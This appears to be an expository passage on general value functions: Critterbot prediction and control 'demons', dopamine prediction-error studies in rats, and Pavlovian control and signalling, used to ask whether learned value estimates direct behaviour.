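Psychologists use the word "nexting" for the way people and many other animals continually predict what they are about to sense, such as the next note of a melody. Modayil and colleagues gave the Critterbot a version of this ability.

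The robot drove around a square wooden pen, about two metres on a side, with a lamp at one edge. It followed the wall by a fixed rule. It went forward by default, slid sideways if the wall was too near or too far, and backed away while turning if something was ahead. It took a random action on 5% of steps. A lap took about 40 seconds.

There were 2,160 demons. Of these, 212 predicted the robot's 53 sensors at four timescales, and the other 1,948 predicted 487 randomly chosen features at the same timescales:

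| Continuation factor | Approximate timescale |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 seconds |
| 0.8 | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.95 | 2 seconds |
| 0.9875 | 8 seconds |

All the demons used the same 6,065 features, of which exactly 457 were active at any moment. They also shared a trace-decay rate of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1 divided by 457. Without the division, each correction would greatly overshoot, because all the active weights change at once.

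An ordinary laptop made and updated all the predictions in 55 milliseconds, within the robot's 100-millisecond cycle. The run lasted three hours and twenty minutes, and the predictions improved most in the first 30 minutes. The eight-second prediction for one light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before the robot had passed it. By the end, the prediction's error was close to that of the best fixed set of weights, which the researchers could calculate only from the complete recording.

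White reports that the median demon among the 212 sensor predictions explained 71% of the variance in its returns after 30 minutes and 80% by the end. The mean was much worse because of a few sensors, mainly thermal ones, whose readings were large but hardly varied. Their demons started from a prediction of zero and took a long time to learn such large values. When White subtracted each sensor's running average from its signal and repeated the learning on the recorded data, the mean rose to 78%. Individual features were harder to predict, with only 30% of the variance explained even after excluding features that never changed.

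The demons learned some things the researchers had not known. The robot's magnetic sensor gave strange readings in one corner of the pen, perhaps because of a power cable under the floor. The eight-second prediction for this sensor still explained 91% of the variance.

The demons' predictions were poor when the robot's motors overheated and shut down beside the lamp. The light normally faded as the robot drove past, so the eight-second prediction started to fall at the usual time, but the robot was stuck and the light stayed at its maximum. The demons slowly adjusted to the new situation. The robot did not try to investigate or get away, and it resumed following its fixed rule once the motors had cooled.

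### From 795 questions to a thousand policies

The nexting demons all predicted what would happen while the robot followed the wall, because that was what it was doing. *Nexting on a Reinforcement-Learning Robot*, a summary from the University of Alberta lab, left off-policy learning to future work. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) studied it in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, using the same robot and features.

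Each of the five target policies repeated one action: go forward, reverse, rotate clockwise, rotate anticlockwise, or stop. Combining these policies with 53 sensors and three timescales of up to half a second gave 795 questions. The robot repeated its last action half the time and otherwise picked one of the five actions at random.

If the robot was already going forward, it went forward again with probability 0.6. If it was doing something else, it switched to forward with probability 0.1. For a demon whose policy was to go forward, the importance ratio was about 1.7 in the first case, 10 in the second, and 0 whenever the robot did anything else. At each step, only the 159 of 795 demons whose policy matched the robot's action learned anything.

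The researchers tested the predictions by interrupting the random driving about every five seconds. A program chose one of the five policies, and the robot followed it for five seconds with learning switched off. The researchers compared the outcome with the demons' predictions, and the robot then returned to the middle of the pen. The run took 7.3 hours, about half of it spent on these tests, and each update cycle took 45 milliseconds.

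The average error ended below 1.0, the error a demon would get by always predicting the average outcome. That is a modest standard, and some individual predictions may have been poor, but the result shows that the demons learned something from random driving about policies that the robot rarely followed for long outside the tests. None of the 795 demons diverged, though some had in earlier runs, when the researchers used a larger step size for the main weights or a smaller one for the second set.

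White and colleagues then moved on to 1,000 questions, each about a different, randomly generated policy. They could not test these directly, because properly checking one two-second prediction takes more than 30 seconds. Checking all 1,000 just once would have taken over eight hours, longer than the whole experiment. Instead, they used the learning data alone to estimate the error that GTD(λ) is designed to reduce. In a separate run with 265 questions, this estimate had roughly tracked the error measured by direct tests.

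Each update cycle took 85 milliseconds on a four-core desktop computer, and the estimated error fell over about seven hours of driving. The falling error is good evidence that the demons were learning, but weaker evidence that their predictions were accurate, since the robot never tried out any of the thousand policies.

These early numbers have since grown. White's 2015 thesis describes 2,500 demons with questions about 300 policies, updated in 91 milliseconds, and 8,000 nexting predictions updated in 85 milliseconds on a newer laptop. Modayil and colleagues expected their method to reach millions of predictions within a decade as computers improved.

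Researchers have also changed the design. *Gamma-Nets* (2019) makes the timescale an input to the value estimate, so one set of weights can make the same prediction at many timescales without a separate demon for each. In 2026, Yan and colleagues predicted machine failure with networks that learned their own features from sensor readings, whereas the Alberta group had designed its features by hand.

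### Accurate values with no route to the motors

In all of these experiments, the robot's actions came from a timer, a few sensor thresholds or a random number generator, and the predictions were displayed on a screen or saved to a file.

Many of these predictions would have been easy to act on. For each sensor and timescale, the 795 demons included one prediction for each of the robot's five actions. For a light sensor, these predicted how much light it would receive if the robot kept going forward, kept reversing, and so on. Such predictions are very close to a set of action values. An engineer could have added a rule that picked the action with the highest prediction, which would have favoured turning towards the lamp.

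White and colleagues did something similar to the sign reversal discussed earlier, but to test their error measures. Partway through the run with 265 questions, they set all the learned weights to zero to see whether the measures would reflect the change. The errors jumped, and the demons began learning again. The rule for choosing actions had never used those weights, so erasing them did not change how the robot chose its actions. In a later version, White reversed the sign of every weight for 245 demons while replaying data recorded from the robot, which had finished driving before those predictions existed.

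Animals may also make predictions that don't immediately affect what they do. Modayil and colleagues cite sensory preconditioning experiments, in which an animal repeatedly encounters a pair of neutral signals, such as a tone followed by a light. Its behaviour shows no sign of learning. If the experimenter later pairs the light with a shock, the animal may also react to the tone, which was never paired with a shock. On this interpretation, the animal had already learned to predict the light from the tone, but the prediction affected its behaviour only after the light came to signal a shock.

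The researchers knew they had not connected the predictions to the robots' behaviour. Degris and Modayil called their closing discussion "What are Demons For?", and suggested using demons to detect surprising events, to plan, to choose useful features or to serve as features themselves. White later built a small example with an extra rule that kept a wheeled robot rotating for as long as one demon's errors were unusually large.

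This is a very clear case of description without direction. The demons learned predictions in the form of value functions by the usual methods, and many were accurate, but the robots did not use any of them to choose actions. This counts against the view that an estimate directs behaviour simply because it has the form of a value.

But the result is unsurprising, because the engineers built the robot so that these predictions couldn't affect its actions. In an agent that learns its own features and its own way of acting, nobody decides in advance which numbers will reach the motors. One could also argue that the time-to-obstacle prediction already had a purpose, since Sutton and colleagues chose it with safety in mind. If having a purpose is enough to make a representation directive, the prediction might be directive even though the robot never acted on it, so the experiment can't show whether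 it was.

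## Goal-seeking value functions learned while the robot acted at random

In the prediction experiments, the researchers supplied each demon's target policy, but a control demon's target policy is greedy with respect to the demon's own estimates. The demon's value function is therefore about getting as much of the cumulant as possible. If any quantity could direct behaviour through its form alone, this value function would be a good candidate.

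### Where the maximum enters

Sutton and colleagues trained both kinds of demon with GQ(λ), a relative of GTD(λ) that learns action values. Each pair of state and action has its own feature vector $x(s,a)$, and the demon's estimate is $w^\top x(s,a)$. At each step the demon averages the features of the actions available next, weighted by how likely the target policy is to choose them:

$$\bar{x}_{t+1} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid S_{t+1})\, x(S_{t+1},a)$$

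It then calculates the error and the eligibility trace:

$$\delta_t = C_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1}\, w^\top \bar{x}_{t+1} - w^\top x(S_t,A_t)$$

$$e_t = x(S_t,A_t) + \gamma_t\lambda\rho_t\, e_{t-1}$$

It uses these to update its two sets of weights as GTD(λ) does, but with $\bar{x}_{t+1}$ in place of the next state's features and $x(S_t,A_t)$ in place of the current state's.

These equations take a maximum over actions only if the designer makes $\pi$ greedy, because $\bar{x}_{t+1}$ then contains only the features of the highest-valued action. The *GQ(λ) Quick Reference and Implementation Guide* (White and Sutton, 2017) lists the target policy as one of the user-provided inputs, so the same code can train a prediction demon or a control demon.

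Suppose a robot turns, receives a cumulant of 1, and can now rotate left, rotate right or stop. The demon's estimates for these actions are 2, 5 and 3. Its estimate for the turn it has just made was 4, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Target policy | Value of the next state | New estimate of the return | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 3 | 3.7 | −0.3 |
| Choose each action equally often | 3.33 | 4 | 0 |
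| Greedy | 5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

These errors don't depend on what the robot does next. It might rotate left, and the control demon would still use the 5.

The greedy policy also enters through the importance ratio $\rho_t$ in the trace. If the robot picks each of the three actions equally often, the ratio is 3 when it takes the greedy action and 0 otherwise. A ratio of 0 erases the trace of earlier actions, so later errors no longer change their estimates. This is correct because those estimates are about what would follow if the robot acted greedily from then on, and it has just taken a non-greedy action. That action still enters the trace, so the demon learns from every action, including those with the lowest estimated values.

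### Eight sensors to maximise

In the first control experiment, the Critterbot turned on the spot. Every tenth of a second it rotated left, rotated right or stopped, choosing at random with a bias towards repeating its last action. Eight control demons learned from this for 100,000 steps, or a little under three hours. Each used a different sensor's reading as its cumulant: four infrared proximity sensors, a magnetic sensor, a wheel-speed sensor, a temperature sensor and a detector for the charging station's beacon. The continuation factor was 0.98, which gives a horizon of about five seconds.

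From time to time, Sutton and colleagues switched learning off and gave one demon's policy control of the robot for 250 steps. They tested each demon 30 times at each stage of training, ten times from each of three starting angles. By the end of training, all eight policies were close to optimal. The policy for the tail's proximity sensor turned the robot quickly clockwise and stopped where the reading was highest. From the same starting position, the policy for the sensor between the robot's "eyes" turned it anticlockwise, overshot slightly and settled. The wheel-speed policy kept the robot spinning.

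When a single demon controlled the robot while learning, it needed about 25,000 steps to become similarly competent. Training all eight one after another this way would have taken about 200,000 steps, twice as many as the random run.

### Driving to a light

For a harder problem than spinning on the spot, Sutton and colleagues let the Critterbot wander its pen for 61,200 half-second steps (about 8.5 hours), with a bright lamp near the floor on one side. At each step, the robot randomly set each of its three wheels to forward, backward or stop, which gave 27 possible actions. A control demon then made two passes through the recorded data to learn how to maximise the front light sensor's reading, with a continuation factor of 0.9.

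The researchers put the robot in the middle of the pen, facing away from the lamp, and gave control to the learned policy. The robot typically turned at once and drove to the light. White reports eight trials, four with the lamp on the south side and four on the west. The robot reached the lamp and stayed there in all eight.

Random driving would almost never have produced this behaviour. A robot choosing uniformly among 27 actions has about a one in 200 trillion chance of matching a greedy policy for ten steps in a row. The demon therefore had to learn its policy from single steps, using its estimate for the next state in place of the rest of a trajectory the robot had never followed.

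White set the step size for GQ(λ)'s second weight vector to zero because this gave the best result for this question. Doing so removed the correction that protects GQ(λ) from diverging, so the method was not guaranteed to work here.

### Before and after the handover

| Situation | Target policy | What chooses the robot's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction demon | Given from outside | Some other rule |
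| Control demon not in charge | Greedy with respect to its own estimates | Some other rule |
| Control demon in charge | Greedy with respect to its own estimates | The same greedy policy |

While the robot spun at random, its control demons were in the middle row. The tail-sensor demon's estimate for "rotate left" answered what White calls a "what-if" question: how high would the readings be over the next few seconds if the robot rotated left now and then took whichever actions the demon rated highest? The robot did not have to act greedily for the question to have an answer, just as a driver can estimate how long another route would take without taking it.

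The test runs moved a demon from the middle row to the bottom one. Learning was off, so its estimates did not change at the handover, but a program now sent the highest-rated action to the motors. This is good evidence for the claim under test, because the same estimates went from having no effect on the robot's movements to determining them.

The eight demons' policies also conflicted. At the standard starting position, one turned clockwise and another anticlockwise. If learning a set of estimates had been enough to direct the robot, it would have had to follow several incompatible policies at once. The estimates could all be accurate together because they were conditional predictions.

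Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues (2010), in *Toward Off-Policy Learning Control with Function Approximation*, call this setting "latent learning", because the agent learns a policy without expressing it in behaviour. Their algorithm, Greedy-GQ, resembles GQ(λ) with a greedy target policy and $\lambda = 0$. Their convergence proof assumes a fixed behaviour policy, so the estimates can't influence how the agent acts. On a seven-state version of Baird's example, where Q-learning diverged, Greedy-GQ found the correct values. In general, though, it may reach only a local optimum.

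The conditional reading is harder to apply to a partly trained demon, because its target policy changes with its estimates. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a handful of updates to deep networks learning Atari games could change the greedy action in a large fraction of states. The question "what would follow if I acted greedily?" may therefore be about a different policy a moment later.

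The estimates may not match the values of any policy. For example, an agent may start with every value at 100 in a world where no return can exceed 10. Q-learning can also produce such values during learning, as Chan, De Asis and Sutton (2020) show with a two-state world in *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making*. When states share weights, the maximum in the Q-learning update can combine choices that no single greedy policy could make. *ConQUR* (2020) describes a case where this leads Q-learning to a policy worth 0.3, although the same features allow one worth 0.5.

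One could instead say that the demon estimates the best possible policy's values, which stay fixed while it learns. Either way, errors in the demon's forecasts don't turn them into instructions.

### Is the maximum already a use?

A critic could object that a control demon uses its estimates even before it controls the robot, because it finds the greedy action by comparing them and picking the largest, as an agent does when it acts.

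A control demon's question, unlike a prediction demon's, includes a preference for more of the cumulant, because its learning target uses the maximum value among the next actions. Reversing the sign of the cumulant simply reverses the sign of a prediction demon's correct values, but this doesn't hold for a control demon. If the next two actions are worth 2 and 1, the maximum is 2, but if they are worth −2 and −1, it is −1 rather than −2. A demon that maximises light therefore learns about seeking the lamp, while one that maximises the negative of light learns about avoiding it.

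But the preference belongs to the policy that the question is about, and someone can read the answer without sharing it. A chess player, for example, works out how good the opponent's best reply would be, which involves a maximum from the opponent's side, and then chooses the move that makes that value as low as possible. In the Critterbot, the learning rule took the maximum to look up a number and used that number to correct weights. Under the claim, training a policy counts as a use only if that policy chooses the agent's actions, and this policy did not choose them until the handover.

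A second objection comes from Sutton and colleagues themselves. They write that control demons can learn "how to achieve goals", whereas a prediction demon's knowledge is "better thought of as declarative facts". This seems to mean that one kind of demon directs and the other describes, even before either controls anything.

However, knowing how to achieve a goal is different from having that goal. A cookbook contains knowledge of how to bake a cake even if nobody uses it. Sutton and colleagues also suggest a way to use a control demon's policy without acting on it, in which a prediction demon predicts what would happen if the robot followed that policy. For example, if a control demon had learned to follow walls, a prediction demon could predict whether the light reading would be high after the robot had followed a wall for as long as it could.

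But giving the demons control of the robot doesn't answer the earlier question about purpose. Sutton and colleagues gave each spinning demon the task of maximising a sensor, and it had that task whether or not it was in control.

### When estimates shape their own evidence

In the tests, the estimates controlled the motors, but the robot's experience did not change the estimates. If a demon also keeps learning, its estimates affect the robot's actions, those actions determine what the robot experiences, and that experience changes the estimates.

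This feedback can correct mistakes, as it did for the maximiser at the junction after someone switched off the lamp. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens without it by training pairs of networks on Atari games. In each pair, an active network chose the moves, and a passive network of the same design learned from the same data in the same order. When tested, the passive network generally played much worse. The two networks gave similar values to the moves the active one usually made, but agreed less about the alternatives. On average across 57 games, their greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states.

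Passive training could also make a network that already played well lose its skill. In another version of the experiment, the researchers copied a trained network, froze the original and trained the copy on data the original generated. The copy's performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. In a separate test, drawing 10–20% of a passive network's training data from its own experience helped substantially, and drawing half closed the performance gap.

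In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem across 31 simulated tasks with agents that learn a model of their environment and practise inside it. Passive agents did worse than active ones, but a passive agent could match the active agent after collecting new experience equal to about 6% of its original dataset. Adding exploratory data also helped.

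The Critterbot's control demons were passive learners too, but two advantages probably help explain their success. First, the robot acted at random, so it tried actions that a greedy agent would neglect. Ostrovski and colleagues found that passive networks did relatively better when the active one acted more randomly. Second, the demons learned only linear weights on fixed features. In the Atari experiments, a passive network performed about as well as the active one when the two shared all but the final linear layer.

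Feedback can also keep a mistake in place. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives an example that can be pictured as a junction with two rooms down each corridor. Going left takes the robot through room B and then D, and going right takes it through C and then E. The rewards still to come are 0 in B, −1 in D, 2 in C and −1 in E, so right is better by 2. But the robot's features are the same in B and E, and the same in C and D, so each pair has to share one estimate.

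A robot that always goes left learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth −1. Because C looks like D, it also expects −1 from going right, so it keeps going left. A robot that always goes right learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth −1. It expects −1 from B, so it keeps going right. Each robot's estimates are correct for every room it visits, and they keep it visiting those rooms. If the rewards are in a different order, the robot switches sides every time it updates its estimates. In a third version, it always ends up on the worse side.

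A robot that tossed a coin at the junction while it learned would break this loop. In the first version, its estimates would settle at −0.5 for B and E and 0.5 for C and D. All four would be inaccurate, but a greedy robot that used them would turn right.

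## Experiments that attach a fixed response to a prediction

When a control demon was driving the Critterbot, a program compared the demon's estimates for different actions and picked the action with the highest estimate. A prediction can also affect behaviour without any comparison of actions, by triggering an existing response. Pavlov's dogs, which already knew how to salivate, learned that a bell meant food and began to salivate when they heard it.

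In sensory preconditioning, an animal learns a prediction before it has any response to attach to it, so the prediction has no immediate effect on behaviour.

### One sound predicts another

The method dates from 1939. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, used it with 14 rats and four sounds:

| Phase | Sounds | Food |
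|---|---|---|
| Preconditioning | A then B; C then D | None |
| Conditioning | B alone; D alone | With B only |
| Test | A alone; C alone | None |

In the first phase, the rats rarely visited the food cup during any sound. In the second phase, they learned to go there when they heard B. In the test, they spent more time at the cup during A than during C, although A had never come with food. C is a fair comparison because it had also predicted another sound in the first phase.

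The rats did not hear A while they were learning about B and food. The natural explanation is that they learned in the first phase that A predicts B, although *Preconditioned cues have no value* notes that behaviour doesn't observably change during that phase.

The first phase doesn't determine the eventual response, either. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021) followed the neutral pairings with a mild foot-shock instead of food, and their rats came to fear both stimuli. The two experiments used different rats, so they don't show one rat's prediction being given two different responses. But the same kind of neutral training led to an approach to food in one experiment and to fear in the other.

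### Dopamine and neutral predictions

Some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine in short bursts when an animal receives an unexpected reward. As the animal learns to expect the reward, the burst moves to the cue that predicts it. This pattern closely resembles the temporal-difference error with reward as the cumulant, and the most popular theory holds that the bursts are that error. On this theory, dopamine signals only value, and a cue gets its value from direct experience of what followed it.

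Sensory preconditioning is hard for this theory to explain. A had never come before a reward, so it should have had no value and caused no more dopamine activity than C. But the 52 probable dopamine neurons that Sadacca and colleagues recorded during the test phase fired more at A than at C. Neurons with a larger difference in firing between A and C also tended to have a larger difference between B and D, with a correlation of 0.63. So the neurons seem to respond to value that the rat has inferred as well as value it has experienced. The response to A is still a response to value, because by then A led to B and B led to food.

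Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release during the neutral phase itself. They recorded at two sites in the striatum, a region that receives signals from these neurons, while 14 rats heard the pairs A–B and C–D. At first all four sounds produced similar dopamine peaks. All the peaks shrank with repetition, as expected if dopamine responds to novelty, but those for B and D shrank faster and further than those for A and C. The same sites later showed the usual reward errors when the rats learned about food.

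The researchers ran two more tests to see whether the rats' expectations were responsible. In five new rats, they reversed the order after training, so that B came before A and D before C. The response to B and D returned at once, now that no other sound came before them. In another six rats, they swapped the second sounds, so that A led to D and C led to B. The response to B and D rose again, but more slowly, over one to three seconds. In this second test, a second sound still followed the first, so the rats must have been expecting a particular sound.

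A GVF learner would produce errors of this kind. Suppose the cumulant is 1 when B starts and 0 otherwise. Before learning, the prediction is 0, so B causes an error of 1. After learning, A raises the prediction to 1, so B causes no error when it follows A, but it still causes one when it occurs without A.

### Could it still be value?

One reply in defense of the value theory is that the sounds weren't neutral. New sounds might be valuable because they could carry information, or the rats might have learned beforehand that sounds often lead to food. Costa and colleagues answer that the response to A shrank as A came to predict B. If B were rewarding in itself, the response to A should have grown, just as the response to B grew during training with food.

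This argument is also a problem for the GVF interpretation. As a learner comes to predict B from A, the error at the start of A should also grow, because A is then an unexpected sign that B is coming. Fading novelty could have hidden this increase, but a defender of the value theory could give the same explanation. The order and swap tests are better evidence because they show that the response depended on which sound the rats had learned to expect.

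A related suggestion is that dopamine tracks salience, or how much a stimulus stands out. Costa and colleagues accept that their results are broadly compatible with this, but they point out that when a stimulus stands out because it is unexpected, its salience depends on a prediction.

In the test phase, the six rats with normal brain function spent more time at the food port during A than during C, but, surprisingly, their dopamine release was similar for both sounds. Sadacca and colleagues had found that dopamine neurons fired differently to the two sounds. The evidence from the test phase is mixed so far, perhaps because firing and release don't always match.

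Recordings also can't show that dopamine causes the learning. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does by using light to activate rats' dopamine neurons. They first taught the rats that one neutral cue, A, predicts another, X. They then presented A together with a new cue, C, before X. Rats normally learn little about C because A already predicts X, an effect called blocking. On these trials the researchers activated the dopamine neurons for one second as X began, which imitated the burst that a surprising X would have caused. On trials with A and another new cue, D, they activated the neurons two or three minutes after X ended.

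They then paired X with food and ran two tests. In the first, the eight rats with light-sensitive neurons spent more time at the food port during C than during D, while eight control rats did not. The artificial burst had therefore taught the first group that C leads to X. In the second, the rats could press levers to hear C or D, and neither group pressed more for C. Both groups did press more for X, which had come directly before food. So C could prompt a rat to look for food even though the rat would not work to hear it.

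Each rat had received only eight of these bursts during C trials, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which the two theories made opposite predictions. Rats respond less to A in the final test if they have heard A and B together too many times, such as 48 times instead of 12. If a burst speeds up learning about the pair, adding one to each of 12 pairings should weaken the response to A. If a burst adds value, the response should be stronger. The usual difference between A and C disappeared in the 14 stimulated rats but remained in the 14 controls. Stimulation had helped the rats learn in the first experiment, which makes it less likely that it simply disrupted learning here, though that could also explain the result.

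Blocking dopamine's effects also weakens learning about pairings of neutral stimuli. Before the pairings, Roughley and colleagues gave rats a drug that blocks one of two types of dopamine receptor, and the rats learned less whichever type was blocked. This doesn't show that dopamine carries an error, because the animals may just need a certain level of dopamine to learn.

The value theory still has some support. *Characterization of nucleus accumbens dopamine dynamics during positive and negative operant reinforcement*, published in July 2026, reports that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose at cues for food or social contact and fell at cues for negative reinforcement, in which an action removes or prevents something unpleasant. Many earlier studies had found that it rose at cues for shock. If dopamine tracked value, it would be expected to fall at unpleasant cues, but the study did not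 test neutral cues. Rats will also press a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons, and Sharpe and colleagues confirmed this for the neurons from their first experiment.

Dopamine probably carries prediction errors about both value and neutral events. If so, the brain uses a similar learning signal for predictions that affect behaviour now and for those that may never affect it, much as temporal-difference learning uses one rule for every cumulant.

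### A threshold and a reflex

Engineers can copy what happened to Pavlov's dogs. They train a GVF to predict some event, choose a threshold and choose a response. This is Pavlovian control. Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, describe the simplest version as a fixed rule with two actions:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_1 & \text{if } V_t > \tau \\ a_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

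$V_t$ is the current prediction and $\tau$ is the threshold. The agent learns $V_t$, but the designer sets everything else. In many versions the event itself also triggers the response, so the robot still reacts if the prediction fails.

Suppose a robot predicts bumps with a cumulant of 1 at the bump, a continuation factor of 0.8 until then and 0 afterwards. If it is sure to hit something in $k$ steps, the correct prediction is $0.8^{k-1}$. With a threshold of 0.5, it responds four steps before the bump, when the prediction is about 0.51. If the robot needs eight steps to stop, the designer could lower the threshold to 0.2, because the prediction eight steps ahead is about 0.21. But the robot would then also stop when there is a one-in-four chance of a bump on the next step and no later risk, because that gives a prediction of 0.25. The best threshold therefore depends on how much warning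 the response needs and on the predictions' accuracy and timescale.

The robot doesn't need a reward or trial and error to find a good response, but it also can't find a better one than the designer chose, because learning affects only when the response happens. Pilarski and colleagues mention less rigid versions, such as making the response stronger as the prediction rises, or combining several predictions, as in a dog that salivates for meat but not while running.

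Modayil and Sutton introduced this approach in a 2014 workshop paper, *Prediction Driven Behavior*. *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta* (Günther, Ady and colleagues, 2019) describes the workshop paper's main experiment. A robot with limited sensors learned to predict collisions and took evasive action when it predicted one, which reduced the strain on its motors. Without the prediction, it could only have reacted after hitting something. The robots described earlier also learned to predict how soon they would reach an obstacle, but they had no rule that made them turn away.

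The word "Pavlovian" does not always refer to a fixed response. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), the Pavlovian part of each agent learns from reward. It uses radio signals to estimate the value of the agent's situation, regardless of which actions are available, and this estimate influences the agent's choices. The cumulant of this estimate is the agent's own reward, whereas a designer can attach a threshold and a fixed response to a prediction of anything.

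### Making a leg step in time

*Pavlovian control of intraspinal microstimulation to produce over-ground walking* (Dalrymple, Roszko and colleagues, 2020) describes a use of Pavlovian control meant to help people who have lost the use of one leg because of damage to one side of the spinal cord. A device could move that leg by stimulating the spinal cord, but it would have to coordinate the movement with the other leg.

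They tested this with eight anaesthetised cats, each in a sling over a walkway. A person moved one of the cat's hind legs by hand through the walking cycle, to represent the leg that would still work after such an injury. Fine electrodes in the lower spinal cord stimulated the muscles of the other hind leg with currents below 130 microamps. Four people took turns moving the leg, which tested the controller on four different styles of walking.

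Sensors measured the force of the moving leg against the ground and how fast the leg was rotating. The controller had to use these readings to decide when to move the stimulated leg on to the next stage of its step. The researchers compared two ways of doing this:

| Controller | What it compared with a threshold | Adjustment for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | The sensor readings themselves | By hand |
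| Pavlovian | Learned predictions of the sensor readings | None needed |

Both controllers produced alternating walking, but the Pavlovian controller's predictions also adapted. It learned to trigger correct transitions within four steps, worked with different cats and walking styles, and recovered from mistakes the researchers deliberately caused.

The learner predicted forces and rotation, but neither the sensor readings nor the predictions specified what a muscle should do. The researchers decided that when they connected each threshold to a pattern of stimulation. They could have used the same predictions to sound a click in time with the cat's steps.

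The reactive controller also worked, so the experiment doesn't show that this kind of control needs a prediction. It also doesn't show how well the method would work in an animal that is awake and walking on its own.

### Waiting for the wind

In these examples the response is a movement, but a prediction can also trigger a signal to another agent, which then decides what to do. In *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (2022), Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues call this Pavlovian signalling and study it in a game called Frost Hollow, in which a player collects heat from sunlight and tries to avoid a cold wind.

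The simple version has seven places in a row. The player gains 0.5 units of heat per step in the sunny area and earns a point for every 6 units, so a point takes 12 steps in the sun. If the wind blows while the player is anywhere except the two sheltered ends of the row, it loses all its heat. In the steady version of the game, the wind blows for two steps after every eight calm ones, so the player has to take shelter at least once before it can earn a point. Reaching shelter takes three steps.

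The co-agent observed only whether the wind was blowing, and from this it learned to predict the next wind. The agent observed its position, its heat and whether the wind was blowing, but had no record of how long the wind had been still. The co-agent sent the agent a token, either 0 or 1, and the agent learned from reward how to respond to each.

The co-agent used one of two GVFs:

| Question | Cumulant | Continuation factor | The token is 1 when |
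|---|---|---|---|
| How much wind is coming? | 1 during wind, otherwise 0 | 0.9 | The prediction is above 2.05 |
| How many steps until the wind? | 1 on every step | 1 until the wind, then 0 | The prediction is 3 or less |

A high answer to the wind question and a low answer to the countdown question both mean that the wind is close, so the designer had to reverse the comparison for the countdown. With perfect predictions in the steady game, the answer to the wind question rises from about 1.91 to 2.13 between five and four steps before the wind, so the token would switch on four steps ahead. With the countdown, it would switch on three steps ahead.

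Butcher and colleagues also varied how the co-agent tracked time. Some versions had a set of features that switched on one after another once the wind stopped. Others had features that each covered a longer stretch of time than the last. The crudest version had one constant feature and no clock. For comparison, some agents had no co-agent, and others had an "oracle" with access to the exact timing of the coming wind.

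The steady game also had a random version, in which the quiet spell varied between five and ten steps, and a drifting version, in which it changed by at most one step each time. Each combination had 30 runs of 5,000 episodes, and each episode lasted 1,000 steps. The best possible score in the steady game was 50 points per episode.

| Co-agent | Steady | Random | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No points | No points | No points |
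| Most learned co-agents | Near the oracle's score | Near the oracle's score | Near the oracle's score |
| Constant feature, wind question, slow learning | 29.9 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Constant feature, countdown, slow learning | Virtually none | Virtually none | One point in one of 30 runs |

The co-agents usually learned useful predictions in under 500 steps, or half an episode. The agents took much longer to learn how to use the tokens. They began to earn points after 200 to 600 episodes and needed about 600 to get close to their final scores.

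The co-agent with one constant feature did about as well as the others when it learned quickly, even though its predictions were backwards. With a constant feature, the countdown has the same estimate $w$ in every situation, and its error on a quiet step is $1 + w - w = 1$. The estimate therefore rises until the wind arrives, although it should fall. If it crosses the threshold as it rises, the token is on just after the wind arrives and off just before it returns.

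This is the wrong answer to the co-agent's question. It can still help an agent that learns from experience, because the agent can learn to take shelter when the token goes off. But a player with a fixed rule to leave the sun when the token comes on would shelter just after the wind had passed and return in time for the next one. The agent's learning could make up for the co-agent's error because nothing outside the agent fixed its response to the token.

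### The same signal for a person

Butcher and colleagues then moved Frost Hollow into virtual reality, with a person as the player. The person walked in a three-by-two-metre space with the sunny spot in the middle, and the co-agent's token made a hand-held controller vibrate. The co-agents were almost the same as in the simple game, apart from adjustments for the longer time between winds, which was initially around 20 seconds.

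The only participant was a member of the research team, who completed ten sessions of nine five-minute trials, working with one of two co-agents or alone. Data from one person can't show how much people in general would benefit, but the trials described in detail show how a person can change the way they use a signal.

In a typical easy trial, with steady wind, the co-agent gave a useful warning before the second wind and was reliable after that. The participant gradually wasted less time sheltering too early. In a typical hard trial, with random wind, the co-agent gave no useful warning until the fourth wind and then missed several more, and the wind caught the participant several times. By the eleventh wind, the participant was relying on their own sense of time again and leaving the sun before the signal came.

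The co-agent's threshold did not change when the participant stopped relying on the co-agent. Its predictions still triggered vibrations in the same way, but whether a vibration led to movement depended on the participant.

In *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control* (2023), a robot arm learned to predict contact with objects in its workspace, with no training before each trial. When the prediction passed a threshold, or the arm touched something, the system sent a token to the arm's controller. The controller could be a person or an automated system, and the two could respond to the token in different ways.

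### Changing the response

A designer can keep a prediction and change the response. A robot that predicts a collision could brake, turn, sound a horn or, if its job is to test bumpers, speed up. Each response would need a different connection from the threshold to the robot's controls, but the GVF's weights could stay the same. This supports the claim that the link between a prediction and an action directs behavior. The link's role is easier to see with a threshold rule than with a greedy agent, because the rule doesn't involve comparing predicted values for different actions.

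However, a new response can change what the robot should predict. Suppose a robot learns to predict bumps under its own current behaviour and turns away whenever the prediction exceeds 0.5. If turning prevents the bumps, temporal-difference learning lowers the prediction until it falls below 0.5, and the robot drives into the wall. Sounding a horn instead of turning would not cause this problem, because it doesn't prevent the bump.

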